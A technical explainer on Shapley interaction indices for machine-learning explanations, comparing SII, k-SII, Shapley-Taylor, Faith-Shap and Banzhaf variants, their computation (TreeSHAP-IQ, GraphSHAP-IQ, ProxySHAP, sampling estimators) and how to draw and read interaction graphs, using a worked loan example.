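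One reason to choose n-Shapley values is that they form a series of increasingly detailed explanations, from one score per feature to a complete decomposition of the model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), a paper on Shapley values for causal effects, recommends them for similar reasons. A drawback is that a feature's main effect changes with the explanation order, even though the model and the prediction stay the same. In the loan example, the main effect of feature A goes from 6 to 5 and back to 6 as the order increases.

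Main effects can also get the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a model with three features that each add 1 to the output and together add a further c. One would expect each main effect to be 1. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3 and belongs to two pairs, each with an SII of c/2. Subtracting half of each pair's SII from the Shapley value leaves a main effect of 1 − c/6. (Their paper gives 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from their definition.) If c is greater than 6, every main effect is negative, although each feature raises the output in every context.

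### Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to avoid this. They keep efficiency and replace the recursive axiom with the interaction distribution axiom. In an AND game with more than k features, this axiom gives zero to every group of fewer than k of those features. It is meant to ensure that the values of these smaller groups reflect only the groups themselves, not any larger group.

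The resulting index has two parts. A group with fewer than k members receives its Möbius coefficient. For k = 2, this means that a node shows what the feature adds when nothing else is known. A group with exactly k members receives its own coefficient and a share of every larger group that contains it:

ST(S) = Σ m(T) / choose(|T|, k),

where T runs over all groups that contain S and choose(|T|, k) is the number of groups of size k inside T. A triple contains three pairs, so each pair in the loan example gets a third of 6. The main effects are 6, 4 and 2, and the pairs are −4 + 2 = −2 for A and B, and 2 for the other two pairs.

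Random orders give the same result. All features now arrive separately, and the context for A and B consists of the features that came before both of them. C comes before both in a third of the orders, so the value for A and B is (2/3)(−4) + (1/3)(2) = −2. Contexts with few known features therefore count for more than they do in SII. The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. Here that point is the empty coalition, and the top-order groups take the place of the remainder term.

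Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the results match intuition better. In their model with the extra term c, all main effects are 1 and each pair receives c/3. In the three-feature majority vote, the main effects are 0 and each pair receives 1/3, which fits a game where no feature alone makes a majority. They acknowledge that the top-order values mix interactions of different sizes, and suggest using a larger k to address this, though this makes the explanation longer.

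They also applied the index to real models. In a movie-review classifier, the negation in "won't be disappointed" produced an interaction equal to 78% of the total change in the score. In a random forest for Boston house prices, most of the influential pairs had interactions opposite in sign to their main effects. They suspect that correlated features are the cause. They replaced missing features with averages, so correlation could not have created these interactions through the removal rule, but a forest trained on correlated features may have learned to use one in place of another.

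### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues take a different approach. The Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem: they are the single-feature scores whose sums come closest to v(S) across all coalitions, given certain weights. Faith-Shap solves the same problem with scores for all groups up to size k. It minimizes

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − (sum of the scores of all groups inside S) ]²,

with w(S) = (n − 1) / [ choose(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]. The fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, which ensures efficiency. These weights put the most emphasis on coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among all indices that solve a regression of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together. They regard this as the natural generalization of the Shapley value, because closeness to the game is a property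 the Shapley value already has and not an extra axiom.

In terms of Möbius coefficients, the solution is

FS(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × [ |S| / (k + |S|) ] × choose(k, |S|) × Σ [ choose(|T| − 1, k) / choose(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] × m(T),

where T runs over the groups larger than k that contain S. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) relies on this form to read Faith-Shap values off decision trees. For k = 2 and a triple, the formula gives each pair half of the triple's coefficient and takes a sixth of it from each single feature. Faith-Shap therefore equals k-SII in the loan example:

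| Index, order 2 | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 6 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| k-SII | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 6 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Faith-Shap | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The agreement is partly expected. Muschalik and colleagues note in their shapiq paper that k-SII at order 2 also minimizes a weighted error, with slightly different weights.

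Tsai and colleagues illustrate the case for Faith-Shap with a task for 11 people. Nobody can do it alone. A team of two or more produces one unit per person, minus p for each pair, because any two people might fail to cooperate. With p = 0.1, the second-order difference for two people is +1.9 with nobody else on the team, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more others. Tsai and colleagues argue that the pair value should be close to −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, SII gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1, so the choice of index determines whether the edge between two people is negative, missing or positive.

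The differences come from the weight each index puts on the empty context, which is about 5% for Faith-Shap, 10% for SII and 18% for Shapley-Taylor. It is not obvious that 5% is right. Nobody produces anything alone, so two people with no other teammates need each other, yet Faith-Shap assigns each person a main effect of 0.95. Tsai and colleagues defend the 0.95 as a description of what a person adds to teams in general.

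Tsai and colleagues' example with p = 0.2 is a stronger objection to Shapley-Taylor. The loss for a full team of 11 cancels its entire output, and Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, although all teams of 2 to 10 people produce something. When all players are alike and k = 2, the index depends only on the values of the empty team, a single player and the full team, so the values of teams of other sizes have no influence. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. SII gives each pair −0.1, and the k-SII correction, which Tsai and colleagues leave out of their comparison, would give each person a main effect of 0.5.

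Faith-Shap values can also be easy to interpret in practice. Tsai and colleagues explained a language model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. In a review containing the words "Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but their interaction value was +0.818.

### Four features that matter only together

Faith-Shap and k-SII separate once there are four features. For the four-way AND, the indices at order 2 choose these solutions to 4a + 6b = 1:

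| Index | Each single feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 |

The only nonzero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the group of four. Representing it requires k = 4, so an ordinary graph with nodes and edges cannot show it.

The pair values follow from how each index weights the contexts. With four features, each pair has one context with neither of the other two features, two with one of them and one with both. The table gives the total weight each index puts on contexts of each size, and it includes the Banzhaf interaction index, a relative of SII.

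| Index | No other feature known | One known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII and k-SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the four-way AND, the difference for any two features is 1 if the other two are known and 0 otherwise, so the last column contains the pair values. With more features, SII still treats all context sizes equally, Shapley-Taylor favors small contexts, and Faith-Shap favors medium ones.

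The negative single values in k-SII and Faith-Shap offset pair values that add up to more than 1. They do not mean that any feature lowers the output. In k-SII, six pairs at 1/3 add up to 2, and four features at −1/4 bring the total back to 1. The offsets grow with the size of the group. According to the shares tabulated in *InstaSHAP*, a ten-way AND has k-SII values of 1/9 for each of 45 pairs and −2/5 for each feature. The pair values add up to 5 and the single values to −4, for an output of 1. In Faith-Shap, the pair values add up to about 2.5 and the single values to about −1.5. In Shapley-Taylor, the pair values add up to 1 and the single values are zero.

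A graph with large positive edges between negative nodes may therefore come from a single interaction among many features, or from real pairwise synergies between features that lower the output on their own. Readers can't tell which from the graph.

### The full set of Möbius coefficients

An analyst can avoid dividing interactions among smaller sets of features by setting k to the number of features. All the efficient indices described here then equal the Möbius coefficients. This is the only choice of k that always preserves the whole game.

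At lower orders, different games can have identical explanations. Suppose a second lender's model has main effects of 5, 3 and 1 for the same applicant, pair effects of −1, 3 and 3, and no three-way effect. It has the same k-SII graph as the original loan example, but the graph describes this model exactly, rather than only on average. In the second model, A alone is worth 5 points instead of 6, and the interaction between A and B is −1 whether or not C is known.

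The full list is long, and the coefficients of large groups are also sensitive to errors in v, because each one adds and subtracts many coalition values. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which contain a single interaction of known size. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely given enough samples. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but could not measure it precisely with a practical number of samples. Using too few samples also produced false effects for smaller groups.

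Möbius coefficients can also mislead someone looking for interacting pairs, since A and C have a coefficient of 0 even though they interact when B is known. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) makes a similar complaint about a model that multiplies three features, where every pair has a coefficient of 0.

### Banzhaf variants

Patel and colleagues favor the Banzhaf interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined alongside SII. It gives every context the same weight, 1/2^(n − |S|). Medium-sized contexts have the most total weight because there are more of them.

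Patel and colleagues' main argument is that when two features are merged, their separate values should add up to the value of the merged feature. For example, one text-processing program might treat "isn't" as a single feature while another splits it into "is" and "n't". The Shapley value doesn't guarantee that the two parts add up to the whole. In the loan example, A and B have Shapley values of 6 and 4, but the merged feature has a Shapley value of 9. Their Banzhaf values are 5.5 and 3.5, which do add up to the merged feature's Banzhaf value of 9.

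However, the Banzhaf values of A, B and C add up to only 12.5, so the index violates efficiency even for single features. Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, which solves the Faith-Shap regression with equal weights for all coalitions and without requiring an exact fit. It also violates efficiency. Muschalik and colleagues prefer the Shapley-based indices for machine learning mainly because these indices account for the whole prediction.

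### A guide to choosing

The choice of index doesn't always matter. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all agree if the model contains no interactions among more than k features and the analyst uses marginal removal. With conditional removal, the features must also be independent, since correlations can create larger interactions in the game than the model contains. A model built from pairwise terms, such as a sum of decision trees with at most two levels of splits, therefore has the same marginal graph under all three indices at order 2.

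In Bordt and von Luxburg's tests, a random forest that predicted income relied heavily on interactions among many features. So did nearest-neighbor classifiers, which base a prediction on the most similar known cases, even though they tended to be less accurate than models without interactions. Comparing two of the indices at order 2 is a simple way to check for interactions among three or more features. If the indices differ noticeably, the game must contain such interactions. Close agreement makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the contributions of several larger groups can cancel out.

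When the indices differ, k-SII is a sensible default for a general-purpose graph, and Muschalik and colleagues recommend it as the default in shapiq. Its edges are SII values, which give equal weight to every context size, and its nodes and edges add up to the prediction. Its weakness is that the nodes contain corrections for larger interactions. Shapley-Taylor is better for an analyst who wants each node to show what a feature does by itself, but its edges absorb all larger interactions and depend more on contexts where few other features are known.

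Faith-Shap is the better choice if people will use the graph to estimate the model's output for partial sets of features, because it minimizes the error of those estimates under its own weighting of the sets. The Banzhaf index is worth considering if the division into features is arbitrary, as with fragments of words, and it matters less that the scores add up to the total. With a handful of features, the analyst can list all the Möbius coefficients and doesn't need to choose an index.

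Whichever index is used, the analyst still needs to look at individual contexts. For the few edges that will influence a decision, the analyst should report the smallest and largest second-order differences next to the average. In the loan example, "−1, ranging from −4 to +2" would show that A and B sometimes reinforce each other. The caption should also state the index, the explanation order and whether the pair values are whole or halved.

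## Computing the values

The loan example has only eight coalitions, few enough to compute its indices by hand. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so 16 features have 65,536, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about a billion. With marginal removal and 100 background rows, 16 features require about 6.6 million runs of the model. The number of results also grows, from 120 pairs and 560 triples with 16 features to 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples with 100.

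With up to about 16 features and a fast model, the simplest approach is to evaluate every coalition, which gives exact values for any index. With more features, exact values require a model whose structure allows a faster calculation. For other models, the analyst has to estimate the values from a sample of coalitions.

### Exact values for tree ensembles

In *Beyond TreeSHAP*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues developed TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that computes exact interactions of any order for random forests and boosted trees. These models add up the outputs of many trees, and each tree gives a fixed output at each leaf. Because the interaction indices are linear, the algorithm can treat each leaf as a separate game and add up the results. When a tree splits on a missing feature, TreeSHAP-IQ follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

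Suppose one leaf gives 10 points to applicants with low income and high debt. In the training data, 40% of applicants have low income, and half of those have high debt. For an applicant who belongs in this leaf, the leaf contributes 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 points when nothing is known, 5 when only income is known, 4 when only debt is known, and 10 when both are known. The leaf's second-order difference is 10 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 3.

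The shortcut works because these numbers are products. Learning the income multiplies the leaf's contribution by 2.5, whether or not the debt is known, and learning the debt multiplies it by 2. The difference is therefore 2 × (2.5 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 3. A feature that is not on the path to the leaf multiplies the contribution by 1, so all its interactions there are zero. On longer paths, the sums over contexts of each size are the coefficients of a polynomial. The algorithm updates this polynomial as it moves through the tree, so it never has to list the contexts.

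The time needed to compute interactions between pairs of features grows with the number of leaves, the depth of the tree and the number of features. Muschalik and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 10,000 times over a naive computation on credit data with 20 features, about 1,000 times on two datasets with 14 and 16 features, and none on California house-price data, which has only 8. For one applicant in the credit data, they computed interactions among up to seven features. The interactions weakened at groups of five, and groups of six and seven contributed almost nothing.

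These branch weights approximate conditional removal, so an edge may partly reflect correlation. TreeSHAP-IQ can also use marginal removal, but its running time then grows with the number of background rows. Muschalik and colleagues recommend a specialized algorithm by Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci for that case. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* extends that algorithm to groups of any size and to most of the common indices.

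### Exact values for graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about graphs, such as molecules. For a molecule, the players are the atoms, and a missing atom gets average feature values. In each layer, the network updates its description of every atom using the atom's direct neighbors. After two layers, an atom's description depends only on atoms within two bonds of it, called its receptive field.

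Muschalik and colleagues' GraphSHAP-IQ algorithm for graph neural networks uses this limit. If the network sums or averages the atoms' descriptions and then applies a linear output layer, v is a sum of terms that each depend on a single receptive field. A group of atoms that does not fit inside any receptive field therefore has a Möbius coefficient of zero. The algorithm runs the model only on coalitions that do fit, computes their Möbius coefficients and converts these into the chosen index.

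In a simple chain of 30 atoms with a one-layer network, a receptive field has at most three atoms, and only 116 coalitions fit inside a receptive field. Real molecules have branches and rings, and most networks have more layers, which raises this number. For one molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 model calls, while evaluating every coalition would have taken about a billion. The speed-up shrinks as receptive fields grow. On a dataset of molecules averaging 41 atoms, it fell from a factor of about a billion with one layer to about a million with three.

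GraphSHAP-IQ depends on the linear output. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced that output with a small neural network, interactions that the method would have missed appeared between atoms that shared no receptive field. For densely connected graphs, they offer an approximate version that ignores groups above a chosen size.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) avoids the restriction on architecture by learning a substitute for v from sampled coalitions. The substitute is a tensor network, a set of small tables linked in the same way as the atoms, and its interactions have exact formulas. On small molecules, its pair values had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the exact ones. A single explanation took 198 seconds, compared with 12 for GraphSHAP-IQ, though TN-SHAP-G was faster on most molecules after 50 repeated queries. But GraphSHAP-IQ can store a molecule's Möbius coefficients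 and derive any index from them later, so few users would need to repeat its computation. The stronger reason to use TN-SHAP-G is that it works on models whose internals are unavailable or whose output layer is not linear.

### Sampling coalitions

For a black box, the analyst can only choose coalitions and observe the outputs. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, get as much as possible from each output by rewriting the index as one weighted sum over all coalitions. In the loan example, the SII of A and B gives a weight of +1/2 to every coalition that contains both features or neither, and −1/2 to every coalition that contains exactly one:

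SII(A, B) = [ (0 + 2 + 6 + 14) − (6 + 4 + 8 + 6) ] / 2 = −1.

The other pairs use the same eight outputs with different signs, so each model evaluation improves the estimates for all pairs. SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random, divides each weight by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results. If enough model evaluations are allowed, it first evaluates all the smallest and largest coalitions and samples only the sizes in between. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average.

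Sampled estimates can also be very noisy, because they add and subtract large outputs that mostly cancel. If an analyst drew from the eight loan coalitions with equal probability, a single draw would give a value between −32 and 56 for an edge whose true value is −1, with a standard deviation of 27.8. After 100 draws, the standard error would still be 2.8. Such a small game doesn't need sampling, but the same cancellation occurs in large ones. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) reduces the noise by sorting coalitions by their size and by which members of the group they contain, then averaging within each class.

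Fumagalli and colleagues compared SHAP-IQ with older estimators on movie reviews of 14 words and images divided into 14 regions. SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate for SII and Shapley-Taylor than sampling random orders of arrival, which updates few pairs per evaluation. A regression method did better than SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap on the reviews. On artificial games with 30 features, SHAP-IQ was the most accurate for all three indices.

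### Regression

Faith-Shap is the solution to a regression, so one can estimate it by solving the same regression on a sample of coalitions. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) extends this method to SII with a separate regression for each group size. A simpler version that fits all sizes in one regression does not converge to SII.

Regression has one unknown for every group. With 100 features and k = 2 there are 5,050 unknowns, so the analyst needs more than 5,050 coalitions, and the computing time grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) lets the user choose which groups to include. It then divides each group's coefficient equally among the group's members and returns Shapley values, so its standard output contains no edges. The coefficients before this division estimate Faith-Shap values if the regression includes all groups up to size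 k.

Recent improvements in estimating Shapley values do not always carry over to interactions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only terms that involve an odd number of features, because the even terms have no effect on Shapley values. The SII of a pair depends only on the even terms. The odd terms cancel because a coalition and its complement (all the features it leaves out) always have the same weight in the sum, as the loan example shows. An estimator that omits the even terms therefore cannot be used to compute the edge.

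### Long inputs

A review of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words, too many to estimate separately. The algorithm in *SPEX* assumes that only a few groups of features matter and searches for them. It writes v as a sum of Fourier terms, each for one group of features. A term's sign depends on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of the features in its group.

SPEX chooses its coalitions so that the terms fall into bins, and it measures only each bin's total. If one term dominates a bin, switching certain features between known and missing will flip the sign of the total or leave it unchanged, depending on which features belong to the term. After several switches, the pattern of signs identifies the term's features, much as an error-correcting code recovers a garbled message. SPEX then subtracts the terms it has found and searches the bins again. With 100 features, it needs about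 20,000 evaluations to find groups of up to five features, although there are 75 million groups of exactly five.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this by a factor of about ten. Butler and colleagues found that important groups of features in language models tend to contain smaller important groups. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from one of the most important groups left another important group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees suit this pattern because each split on a path adds one feature to those before it. ProxySPEX therefore fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, extracts their Fourier terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the two tasks. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n evaluations, or about 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review.

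They judged the result by how well it reproduced the model's outputs on random coalitions, where it beat a linear regression without interactions by roughly 15% to 25%. This is limited evidence that the Shapley interactions are accurate, because nearly all random coalitions drawn from 300 words contain between 124 and 176 of them, while SII gives every context size the same weight. An approximation could score well and still be wrong for contexts with very few or very many words, which together strongly influence the edges.

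### ProxySHAP, step by step

*Proxy-Based Approximation* introduced ProxySHAP, which combines fitted trees with sampling, in May 2026. The method relies on linearity, which means that the interactions of v equal the interactions of any approximation to v plus the interactions of that approximation's errors.

ProxySHAP first samples coalitions and runs the model on them. It draws a size at random, followed by a coalition of that size, so small and large coalitions are well represented. It then fits boosted trees that predict v from yes-or-no inputs, one for each feature, indicating whether the feature belongs to the coalition. These trees only approximate the game, and the model being explained can be of any kind.

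To see the remaining steps, suppose that the proxy for the loan example is a single tree with four leaves, fitted to all eight values. Always choosing the split that reduces the error most gives this tree:

| Leaf | A missing | A known, C missing | A and C known, B missing | A, B and C known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The third step is to compute the interactions from the leaves. Only the last two leaves can contribute to the edge between A and B, because only their paths test both features. The last leaf is a three-way AND worth 14 points, and SII assigns half, 7 points, to each pair. The other leaf, worth 8 points, requires A and C but excludes B. It is equivalent to an 8-point AND of A and C minus an 8-point AND of all three features, and the subtracted AND contributes −8/2 = −4 to the edge between A and B. The proxy's edge is therefore 7 − 4 = 3.

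The general formula needs only a few counts. For a leaf with output c that requires r features and excludes q, and a group S with u members among the excluded features, the contribution to SII(S) is

c × Σ (−1)^(i + u) × choose(q − u, i) / (i + u + r − |S| + 1),

where i runs from 0 to q − u. The leaf contributes nothing if its path does not test every member of S. The time for one group thus grows only with the number of leaves, whereas the extraction in ProxySPEX can take time that grows exponentially with the depth of the trees.

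The proxy's edge of 3 is far from the true value of −1 because the tree is too simple. The fourth step corrects this using the errors, which are v minus the tree's output. The errors are −3 with nothing known, 1 with only B known, −1 with only C known, 3 with B and C known, and 0 for the other coalitions. Applying SHAP-IQ's weighted sum to them gives (−3 − 1 − 1 − 3)/2 = −4, and adding this to the proxy's edge gives 3 − 4 = −1.

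The correction is exact here because all eight errors are available. In a large game it must be estimated from the sampled coalitions, but the errors are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the estimate varies less than one made from the outputs directly. If the analyst drew fresh coalitions with equal probability, the standard deviation of a single draw would be 27.8 for the outputs and 4.9 for the errors. ProxySHAP instead uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and estimate the correction, which made it more accurate in tests.

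### The 2026 benchmark

*Proxy-Based Approximation* compares ProxySHAP with KernelSHAP-IQ, ProxySPEX, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and random-order sampling on 54 datasets. The datasets cover tables, images, text, molecules, image-text pairs and artificial games, and 32 come from TabArena, a collection of tabular benchmarks. The explained models include boosted trees, transformers and graph neural networks. Unless otherwise noted, the results are averages over 30 explained predictions per dataset.

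To test accuracy, the benchmark computes the true values by evaluating every coalition in games with up to 25 features, using exact tree algorithms for larger tables, and using GraphSHAP-IQ for molecules. In the artificial games, the true values are known from how the games are constructed. The benchmark measures accuracy as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values. A result of 0.01 means that the typical error is a tenth of the typical interaction. But strong interactions dominate both sums, so a method can score well while getting many weak edges wrong.

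ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. The best earlier methods were ProxySPEX for small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones. Using a linear proxy with one term per group instead of trees sometimes made ProxySHAP more accurate, but became impractical with many features. Tuning the tree settings reduced the error substantially, and a preset based on settings that often worked well performed about as well as full tuning for small and medium budgets.

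ProxySHAP also kept its advantage on the benchmark's models that aren't boosted trees. Many of the tabular models are boosted trees, which are easy to approximate with another set of boosted trees, so results on those models alone might overstate the advantage.

For CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, the true interactions are unknown. The test used 200 image-text pairs with about 60 to 72 players each and checked whether removing the players an explanation ranked highly changed the score. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the regression method from earlier work on CLIP. The correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

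### When to correct the proxy

The correction removes the proxy's bias but adds sampling noise, and the noise grows with the size of the groups. For m independent draws of a coalition, the variance of a sampled Shapley interaction is at most on the order of

V² × n^(k − 1) / m

for groups of k = 2 or more features, where V is the largest absolute value in the sampled game. For single features, log n replaces the power of n. When the method samples only the proxy's errors, V is the largest error.

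The proof in *Proxy-Based Approximation* also gives the constants in the bound. With 30 features and 10,000 coalitions, the standard error is at most about 3% of V for a single feature, 9% for a pair and 27% for a triple. A budget that is large enough for a SHAP bar chart can therefore be too small for a graph with hyperedges. The bound does not strictly apply to ProxySHAP, because ProxySHAP reuses its coalitions, but the tests on the 32 TabArena datasets showed the same pattern. The correction greatly improved pair values in small and medium games, but for larger groups of features it could increase the error, even in medium games with large budgets.

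The paper recommends using the correction mainly with fewer than 30 features. For larger games, it does so only if the number of coalitions is much greater than n^(k − 1). In its medium-sized games, this meant budgets above 10,000.

The correction also affects which edges appear in the graph. Without it, two features that never appear on the same path in the fitted trees get a value of zero, so an edge may be missing only because the sample was too small for the trees to find the interaction. With the correction, nearly every pair gets a nonzero value, and many of the weak edges are noise.

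### Choosing a method and a budget

The type of model and the number of features usually settle the method:

| Model | Features | Method | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | up to about 16 | every coalition | 2^n |
| Tree ensemble | more than 16 | TreeSHAP-IQ, or the specialized algorithm for marginal removal | none, since the algorithm reads the trees |
| Graph neural network with linear output | more than 16 | GraphSHAP-IQ | one per coalition that fits in a receptive field |
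| Other | 17 to 29 | ProxySHAP with correction | start with 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Other | 30 or more | ProxySHAP without correction | start with 8 × n log₂ n |

The last starting point uses the largest number of evaluations in Butler and colleagues' tests, about 5,300 for 100 features and 80,000 for 1,000. Neither starting point guarantees a given accuracy. A practical check is to double the number of evaluations and see whether the strongest edges keep their signs and approximate sizes. If this requires too much computation, the analyst can combine features into larger units, such as sentences instead of words.

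### Attaching an uncertainty to each edge

Exact methods have no error from sampling coalitions, but their values still depend on the background data. SHAP-IQ's estimates are averages over random draws, so each edge can have an ordinary confidence interval. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the 95% interval for a Shapley value as the estimate ± 1.96s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n draws, and the same formula works for an edge.

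The formula assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true for a finite sample. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) warns that the size of the resulting inaccuracy is unknown. Fumagalli and colleagues prove a bound for SHAP-IQ that does not assume normality. This bound replaces 1.96 with 4.47, which makes the interval more than twice as wide, and it still requires an estimate of the standard deviation.

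ProxySHAP has no such formula, because its trees depend on all the sampled coalitions together. The analyst can repeat the procedure about ten times with newly sampled coalitions and report how much each edge varies. This measures random variation but not bias. In the loan example, the four-leaf tree would give A and B an edge of 3 on every run that used all eight coalitions, although the true value is −1.

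Testing the proxy on coalitions it has not seen can reveal some of this bias. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if a proxy is wrong by at most ε for every coalition, its SII for a pair is wrong by at most 4ε. This limit is often loose. The loan tree's largest error is 3, so the limit is 12, but the edge is wrong by only 4. In their experiments, proxies that predicted unseen coalitions well also tended to give accurate pair values. They caution that values for larger groups can be poor even when these predictions are good.

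Estimating the SII directly is safer for the few edges that matter most. The analyst draws a context size between 0 and n − 2, draws a random context of that size from the other features, and computes the second-order difference from four evaluations. The average over many contexts is an unbiased estimate, and its standard error can be computed in the usual way. In the loan example the differences are −4 and 2, with a standard deviation of 3, so 100 evaluations give 25 differences and a standard error of 0.6. Sampling single coalitions gave a standard error of 2.8 with the same number of evaluations, though it estimated all the pairs at once. The individual differences also show how much the interaction varies between contexts.

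*Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes an efficient way to divide a sampling budget among pairs. A pilot run estimates the standard deviation for each pair, and later samples go to the pairs where they shorten the confidence intervals most. If the sample of background rows is also small, the intervals should include the error it introduces, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) does for Shapley values.

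This check should use new contexts. Thirty features have 435 pairs, and about 22 of their 95% intervals will miss the true value even if every interval is valid. Chance is more likely to have inflated the strongest estimated edges than the rest, and reusing the same samples would repeat the exaggeration.

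## Drawing an undirected graph

Computing the interactions gives one number for each feature and one for each group of features up to the explanation order. The loan example has six numbers at order 2, which fit easily in a table. With twenty features there are 210, and a drawing makes it easier to find the strong interactions and see which features they share. But the scale, the omitted edges and the averaging method can each change what a reader concludes from the same numbers.

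### The SI-Graph

In their work on graph neural networks, Muschalik and colleagues give a formal definition of an interaction graph, which they call the SI-Graph (SI stands for Shapley interactions). It is an undirected hypergraph, meaning that its edges have no arrows and can join more than two nodes. It has three components:

(N, P_k(N), Φ_k),

where N is the set of features, P_k(N) is the set of all groups of at most k features, and Φ_k gives each group a value. The value of a single feature belongs to its node, and the value of a larger group belongs to the edge or hyperedge that joins its members.

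The index is efficient, so the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features). Muschalik and colleagues describe this total as the model's prediction, which is accurate if v(no features) is zero. Otherwise the reader has to add the baseline, v(no features), to get the prediction, and the drawing does not show it.

For a classifier, the edges are computed from the logit of the predicted class, the score that the model later converts into a probability. The choice of output affects the edges. Suppose a logistic regression gives log odds of 0 with nothing known, and two features each add 1. In log odds, the effects add up, so there is no edge. The predicted probability, however, rises from 50% to 73.1% with either feature and to 88.1% with both, so the edge is 88.1 − 73.1 − 73.1 + 50 = −8.1 percentage points. The caption should therefore state the unit of the output.

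### Size, color and scale

The documentation of shapiq describes the usual encoding. The size of a node or edge shows the strength of its value, and the color shows the sign, red for positive and blue for negative. A triple appears as three arms that meet at an extra point that does not represent a feature.

With k-SII values, the loan example gives three different drawings:

- At order 1, there are three red nodes and no edges. A has a value of 6, and B and C look identical at 4.
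- At order 2, the nodes have values of 5, 3 and 1. Strong red edges of 3 join C to both A and B, and a faint blue edge of −1 joins A and B.
- At order 3, the nodes have values of 6, 4 and 2. Both red edges are gone, the blue edge between A and B has grown to −4, and a red hyperedge of 6 joins all three features.

The total is 14 each time. In the order-2 drawing, C looks like the center of the network and A and B seem almost unrelated. In the order-3 drawing, A and B are the only pair with an edge.

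The shapiq source code divides each value by the largest absolute value in the graph, including the nodes, and uses the result for both edge width and opacity. An edge with half the maximum value is half as wide and half as opaque, so it looks considerably less than half as strong. Nodes have a minimum size, and with the default settings the strongest node has only about twice the area of a node whose value is close to zero. Readers therefore can't compare a node with an edge by eye, and it is safer to print the values next to important edges.

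Each graph has its own scale, so an edge of 0.3 in one graph can look the same as an edge of 30 in another. This matters for any series of graphs. For example, Muschalik and colleagues explained a model that predicts how far chlorine has spread through a water network. They drew graphs for successive times, in which the important nodes followed the flow from the reservoir. In shapiq, setting the same maximum for all the graphs makes them comparable.

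Node positions usually have no meaning. By default, shapiq puts the features on a circle in column order. For molecules, Muschalik and colleagues draw the interactions over the chemical structure, where a colored edge can join two atoms that are not bonded.

Other software uses color differently. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 paper on network plots and heatmaps, uses an intense purple line for a strong interaction, and the color does not show a sign. According to its PyPI page, the ShapInteractions package colors a node red if the feature correlates positively with the model's predictions across the data. A red node can therefore represent a feature that lowers a particular prediction.

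### What a pairwise drawing loses

Most published graphs stop at pairs, so interactions among three or more features have to appear as something else. A three-way AND worth 1, for example, has an SII of 1/2 for each pair. A game with three separate pair interactions of 1/2 has exactly the same edges. The table adds a variant in which each feature also lowers the output by 1/6 on its own, and gives the k-SII values at order 2:

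| Game | Each node | Each edge | Total | Output with two features known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way AND | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three separate pairs | 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Three separate pairs, minus 1/6 per feature | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |

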